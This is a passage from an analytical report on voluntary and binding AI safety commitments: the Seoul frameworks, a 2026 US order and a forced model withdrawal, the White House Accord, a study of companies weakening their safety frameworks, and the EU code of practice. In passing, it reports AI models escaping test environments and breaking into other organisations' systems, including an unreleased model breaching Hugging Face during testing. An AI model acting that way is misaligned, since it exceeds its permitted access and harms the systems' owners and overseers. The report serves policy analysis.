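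The commitments were worded so vaguely that companies could comply with little effort. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most of them were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but Stein-Perlman thought even such a scheme "arguably complies". Chemical companies had the same freedom under Responsible Care, where they could count using less office paper as reducing waste.

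The study can't show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and scored them only once, so they couldn't compare them with companies that hadn't signed or with their own scores from an earlier year. For example, all sixteen companies had published their models' capabilities, which a company trying to sell a model would do without a pledge.

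There are also signs of a selection effect. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they need to do little to keep a promise to protect model weights.

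The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Belonging to the forum usually earned a company one of the 30 points, but that accounts for only about 3 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

The scores stop three weeks before a change of government that could have provided a better test. The Biden administration had promised "decisive action" to keep Americans safe, and companies might have expected regulation to follow their pledge. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If the companies had acted mainly to prevent regulation, their efforts should have slackened after that.

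Several people told Transformer that the commitments were still a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Wang and colleagues recommend that future voluntary pledges define what counts as success, fit each kind of company, and require evidence that the public can check, such as a report six months after signing.

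### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a promise that was much easier to check. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called on each of them to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published one, though they may disagree about its quality.

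METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve that existed in December 2025, ten of which came from companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

| Original Seoul signatories | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework on METR's list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
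| No framework on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the deadline, six of the original sixteen signatories had not published a framework that METR counted. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its final version late, in August 2025. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul. Besides the ten frameworks from the original signatories, METR counted two from Magic and Nvidia, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

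Ten of the sixteen signatories published frameworks, but that count overstates the pledge's effect because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before signing. The pledge is more likely to have influenced the other seven. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the summit, which suggests that the summit date affected their timing. But the EU was drafting its code of practice at the time, and the drafts called for similar documents, so some companies may also have been preparing for binding rules.

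The Seoul promise also seems to have led companies to publish information that they had not published under the White House pledge. Wang and colleagues gave Meta and Cohere zero for protecting model weights at the end of 2024. A year later, both companies had frameworks with a section on this protection. These sections describe what the companies intend to do, which is weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

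The frameworks differ considerably in content. In Seoul, companies pledged to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the frameworks of eight original signatories, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in six. Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. By that stricter count, six of the 16 companies had done roughly what they promised. Several companies have since loosened their frameworks.

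In 2025 companies and their critics also argued about safety reports for particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card, a short report on a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August.

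Google and OpenAI argued that the type of release in question did not need a report yet, or did not need one at all. They did not claim to have reported on time. If the commitment were binding, a regulator or court could reject that argument. Under a voluntary commitment, the company decides which of its products the promise covers, and critics can object but cannot overrule it.

### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

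In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration considered having the government vet new AI models before release. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order*, an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made the vetting mandatory. Axios reported in May that the leading companies were cooperating with the White House and saw a need to do so "to avoid more draconian steps".

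The order that Trump signed on 2 June does not require anything of the companies. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order asks them to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the shorter period was a victory for the industry.

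Companies facing a possible mandatory scheme ended up with a voluntary one and a review period a third as long as first planned. This resembles the bargaining in Segerson and Miceli's model, in which the threat of a law determines what a company will accept. Some of the companies may have conceded very little, since Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed agreements, by the end of 2024, that let a US government institute test their models.

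Legal commentators criticised the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it laid the basis for a workable system of regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, is more worried about the government's existing power, and argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

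The government used that kind of discretion ten days after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls, the laws that restrict which technology companies may supply to foreigners, and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

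There is a good case for that description. Under a licensing system, a company may not sell a product until an authority approves it. No US law requires such approval for AI models, and a developer that declines to submit one under the June order breaks no rule. But the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, so a developer would be rash to ignore a request to see the next one.

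In a normal licensing system, however, applicants also know what they must do to get a licence. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, and Conner points out that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Developers therefore face something closer to a veto than a licence. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the export-control order had high obligation, but outsiders could see very little precision in the standard behind it.

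A forced withdrawal works like a very large fine, *F*, in the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing two models costs a developer $20 million a day. A 19-day withdrawal, as long as Anthropic's, would then cost $380 million. Even a 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $19 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. Submitting a model voluntarily could make sense for that reason alone, provided the developer believes that cooperation makes a withdrawal less likely.

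The withdrawal is unusually clear evidence that a binding order can change what an AI company does, since Anthropic would almost certainly not have taken down its two best models without one. It is much weaker evidence that such orders improve safety. The models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and an order to withdraw a product does not necessarily lead a company to test the next one more carefully. If developers don't know what would have satisfied the government, they may lobby officials instead of improving their safeguards.

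### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one.

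The Accord came after several companies had disclosed that their models had gone beyond test environments or got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection the Accord calls for. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

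Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) confirms that it is not legally enforceable. A company that breaks it risks only its reputation and whatever the government might do next. The text includes the line that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

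The companies therefore had little reason to expect a new law from this administration, but more reason to worry about existing powers after what the Commerce Department did in June. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that oversees the Accord, took a similar tone in October, when its leaders warned at a meeting that delays in reporting incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, so the warning came without a stated penalty.

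Opinions of the Accord differed, even among those involved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought the Accord balanced regulation with freedom to innovate, and noted that innovation can also make models safer.

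In September the Accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House published the first ones, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
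| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates. On 1 January journalists can ask the six signatories whether they have hired an auditor, much as reviewers in Britain count the women on company boards each year. With so few signatories, any company's failure would also be easy to notice, whereas a Norwegian company could miss the board quota without standing out from the rest of its industry before the quota became binding.

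But the deadlines apply mostly to preparations, and a company could meet all five before its auditor had examined a single model. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is none for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined. The last commitment is worded even more loosely. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company could miss that date and still say it had tried.

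Responsible Care's codes were so vague that an auditor could hardly fail a chemical company, and compulsory audits made no discernible difference on average. The auditors of AI companies will have the same difficulty if each company writes its own minimum standards. These auditors also report to the company's board, whereas inspectors under the Bangladesh Accord published their findings within about six weeks. The six AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could help if the standards are specific.

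Even if the companies comply fully with the Accord, it might change little of what they do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Five of the six signed the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence that all five had used outside experts to test their models by the end of 2024. The Accord goes further than outside testing by including an audit of a company's internal controls and a board committee that has to follow up on the results. Those parts are the most likely to change what companies do, at least in companies that did not already have them.

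As of early December, the companies had agreed to the dates and to deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, but no deadline had passed. Evaluators will have to be careful about what they later credit to the Accord. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. If it had done so a week later, the decision could easily have looked like an early result of the Accord.

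## Revisions of AI companies' own safety frameworks

Each signatory of the White House Accord will write its own minimum standards, so it will probably be able to rewrite them too. Developers can already rewrite the safety frameworks that many of them promised in Seoul. When such a promise becomes expensive, a company can keep it, break it or change it. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a promise would cost a developer $50 million, openly breaking it would cost $80 million in lost reputation and regulatory risk, and publishing a weaker version with an explanation would cost $20 million. The developer would save $30 million by weakening the promise instead of keeping it. If it couldn't change the promise, it would keep it, because breaking it would cost more. A company can't rewrite a statute itself, though it can lobby against it or look for gaps in it.

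### 710 commitments across twelve revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often companies use this freedom. Zhu collected the published frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had issued more than one version. She compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one and then looking for additions. This produced 710 entries, in which a commitment that lasted through several versions appears more than once.

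Zhu counted any statement of what a company does or will do as a commitment and ranked each one by the strength of its wording. The strongest are those that use "must", "will" or "commit to", along with plain descriptions of current practice. "Intend to", "aim to" and "expect to" come next, followed by "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage".

A change is material if it moves a commitment up or down this ladder, or if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, what the company will disclose, or what happens after a particular test result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, defined one danger threshold partly by comparison with the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates", a material change because it makes the threshold less precise.

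Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75 percent), the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. The older versions contained about 540 commitments, so companies weakened, removed, or moved roughly 43 percent of them at the next revision. About as many stayed the same.

The table covers the eight revisions that companies explained in a changelog, announcement or similar account. The last column gives the share of material changes, including additions, that a reader could not clearly identify from that account.

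| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
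| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In the latest, a general criterion for acceptable risk replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a standard test.

The 75 percent figure excludes 173 additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to 48 percent. Meta accounts for a third of the additions, and without Meta the share would be 55 percent. None of these percentages measures how much protection a framework offers, because a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a dropped promise to stop training. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the 75 percent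 figure to 70 percent.

### Changes the companies did not point out

Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The accounts failed this test for 252 of the 392 material changes in the table (64 percent). They failed for 30 percent under a more lenient test, which they could also pass by mentioning the type of commitment but not how it changed. Google DeepMind's account of its vaguer threshold passes only the lenient test, since the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

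Companies sometimes announce an important weakening of their frameworks plainly. Meta reported in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Longer accounts are not necessarily clearer. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework but left two-thirds of the material changes unclear, while Google DeepMind explained a smaller revision more clearly in 358 words. The most reliable way to show what changed is a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

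Companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient test, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment but often did not say they had loosened it. Zhu does not infer a motive such as concealment, because the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

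Companies have made some revisions without changing the version number. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its framework with a text that no longer covered models that match the best available models but don't exceed them.

The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, decided the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Repeated runs and two other Claude models mostly agreed on whether a change was material and on its direction, but agreed less on whether the company had announced it. One round of checks lowered the lenient figure from 53 to about 30 percent, while the strict figure barely changed. All these models come from Anthropic, whose revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, and comparing the models would not reveal errors they share. The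 finding that most changes weakened the frameworks is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how many went unannounced.

The threshold for calling a change "material" is also low. Anthropic (2026) said version 3.1 of its framework contained two minor clarifications that did not significantly change its substance. Zhu found five material changes in the same version, four of which weakened it. These descriptions can both be right, so counting material changes is not enough to assess the promises that would burden a company most.

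### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

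Narrower promises to pause remained. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter protection against theft, the company promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was the third of its safety levels.

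Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet. The closest equivalent in the new text applies only when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

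The new wording weakens the commitment, although it keeps the word "will". The old duty depended on what the model could do and how well Anthropic could protect it, while the new one also depends on Anthropic's rivals. This clause would not require a pause in a close race, when pausing would harm the company most.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either.
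- Governments had moved slowly on safety and given priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, because a promise that sounded strong but was easy to meet would have misled readers more than openly retreating from it did.

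The company also says the old policy worked at the lower level. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. By Anthropic's account, then, the promise changed the company's behaviour while the cost of keeping it was reasonable, and the company rewrote the promise before reaching the levels where that cost might not be. This fits the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL* well, since the cost of compliance, *C*, was about to rise and nobody could impose a fine.

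In place of the old promises, version 3.0 requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also requires a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which the company calls targets and not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters. But Anthropic chose both the goal and the date, and had "moderate confidence" of success when it set them. Meeting such a goal does not show that the company did more than it would have done anyway, as with the targets that German companies set for women executives.

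The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. However, the company had always been free to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. Anthropic could therefore comply with its policy at all times and still never pause, although some people had taken the pause as a fixed promise.

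Later that year Anthropic held back a model even though its old promise was no longer in place. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company postponed a release by six weeks in November to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) specifies that the pause applied to general release, a smaller step than halting training.

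So a company can delay a model without having pledged to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so this delay may also have cost the company little. Nolan adds that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which gave it a reputational reason to act.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

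OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta version in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The new version has two danger thresholds. A model's capability is "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it opens up new routes to severe harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a new section on what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

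OpenAI's reason is that a competitor's release could raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This reasoning has some merit, because if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents less harm.

The least careful developer could end up setting the standard for the rest. Suppose five developers have safeguards that score 90 on some scale, and a sixth releases a model whose safeguards score 40. A rule that only required safeguards stronger than the sixth developer's would allow each of the others to drop to 41. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause soon after publication.

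OpenAI disclosed the clause in the changelog, though as a clarification of its "focus on marginal risk", and more plainly in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). None of the changelog's twelve items mentions another change, to outside testing. In the beta version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models. Under the new version, it works with outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

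The framework's strongest promise was that OpenAI would "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards for them. In August 2026, the company concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 percent more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

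The pauses are some evidence that the promise held, but OpenAI had good reason to stop even without a framework, because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the pauses amounted to a full halt in development.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, just as the framework's most demanding commitment became relevant. The 2025 text had already said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, which makes the timing less suspicious than it looks.

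OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and that common rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do.

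### Competition or better knowledge

These revisions could mean that companies drop promises when competition makes them hard to keep. They could also mean that companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew which safeguards would work, and have been correcting them since.

There were three weakenings for every strengthening. The changes should be more balanced if companies were only learning, since they would sometimes discover that their rules had been too lax. The imbalance is not conclusive, however, because the first drafts may have been too ambitious in general, and three of the twelve revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

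A discovery about testing is a reason to change a test, but it doesn't explain the new clauses that make safeguards depend on what competitors do. Three leading developers made similar changes within ten months. In April 2025, OpenAI added its clause on competitors. In September, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets the risk from rivals' models inform its own release decisions, and in February 2026 Anthropic tied its promise to delay to its lead over competitors. The companies might reply that they learned a lone pause does little good if others carry on. But that is a lesson about competition, and it would not have led them to weaken a rule that bound every developer.

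Other changes look more like corrections. Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or after six months of improvements. It now publishes risk reports on a regular schedule, which is simpler and may catch problems that the old trigger missed. A single revision can contain both kinds of change, so it makes more sense to judge each commitment separately than to judge the framework as a whole.

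Several kinds of evidence would help show whether companies weaken commitments because of competition or because they learn that the commitments don't work. Researchers could estimate how much each commitment burdens a company, since competition should lead companies to drop burdensome promises, while learning should lead them to drop useless ones regardless of the burden. They could also check whether a company published new evidence before it weakened a rule, and whether experts with no commercial stake would have made the same change on that evidence. New laws may provide the best test. Companies that dropped a promise because of competition should be willing to restore it once their rivals have the same duty, whereas companies that dropped it because it did not work should oppose it as a law too.

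Amodei's position partly fits the first pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing it down and proposed legislation to control the pace of the whole industry. However, he expressed this support in an essay, and a company can endorse a rule it does not expect to pass.

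### Before and after January 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers that make a material change to their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared revisions made before and after the law took effect. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67 percent in the five later ones. In a comparison that also includes xAI, the share of changes that weakened a framework fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent.

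These figures can't show whether the law had any effect. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind explained a revision both before and after the law took effect. The share of changes not clearly identified rose from 56 to 67 percent at Anthropic and fell from 75 to 48 percent at Google DeepMind. Each of the other companies appears in only one period, so a difference between the periods may just reflect which companies are in each. Developers also knew about the law before it took effect, and the EU's code was already influencing what they wrote.

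Even full compliance might not have made the changes easier to spot, because a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. Britain's comply-or-explain rule has a similar weakness, since companies can satisfy it with a poor explanation. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, which a regulator could check by comparing the old and new versions.

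One small revision suggests that binding rules can also weaken voluntary promises. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in the EU's code, and explained in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft seems to have lowered its promise to match the required minimum, whereas Galbiati and Vertova's students did not reduce their contributions to match a low one. Microsoft may still hold the discussion more often than it has to.

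## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU code that Microsoft used as its new minimum is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

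A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the code and following it. Independent experts drafted the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no legally binding obligations. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act, but must show in another way that it meets them. This resembles Britain's comply-or-explain rule, except that the alternative is judged by a regulator instead of by shareholders.

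### What signing gains a company

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the Commission's guidelines. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account a company's commitments under the code.

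In the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, signing may therefore lower both the chance of punishment, *p*, and the fine, *F*. That gives even a company that plans no changes a reason to sign. Companies that already do most of what the code describes can get these benefits with the fewest changes, so a selection effect is likely.

The code still influences companies that refuse to sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, expected developers to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters "another way".

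The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes ways to comply with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Those that sign it promise to:

- write a safety framework and review it at least every twelve months
- assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model
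- define what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level
- guard the model against misuse and theft
- give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable
- report serious incidents quickly, for example within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul. Each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so it could comply by setting a lenient limit. But it now has to justify that choice to a regulator, which no one could require under the Seoul commitments. The public learns less, because a company has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

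### A year of duties without penalties

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for a year they were legally binding without any penalty. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) adds that enforcement for models already on the market starts only in 2027.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined more than a year's revenue. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market.

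In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU still began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on the original date.

### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign when the duties began (Kroet, 2025). The table shows the position in September 2026, when the Commission listed 21 full signatories.

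| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters (original Seoul signatories) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed all three chapters (others) | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
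| Other leading developers not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act requires companies in general terms to assess and reduce risks. The code states that it adds no new duties, but it describes in detail how to do this. A company that hoped to spend less on meeting the general duty could reasonably see that detail as an extra burden.

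xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. It still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

### Signatories and non-signatories in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) allows a rough comparison between signatories and other companies. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas.

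Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then across the six areas. In the table, an A is 4.0 points, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Status under the code | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.66 | B- |
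| OpenAI | Signed | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Refused | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | Not on the list | 0.88 | D- (none published) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not on the list | 0.87 | D- (none published) |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | 0.47 | F (none published) |
| Mistral | Signed | 0.33 | F (none published) |

The four full signatories averaged about 1.8 points, twice the average of the four companies that signed no part of the code. This is poor evidence that the code improved their conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks more than a year before the code existed. Three of the four non-signatories are Chinese and work under different rules at home. Signing the code is also one of the 37 indicators, so signatories earn some credit for signing.

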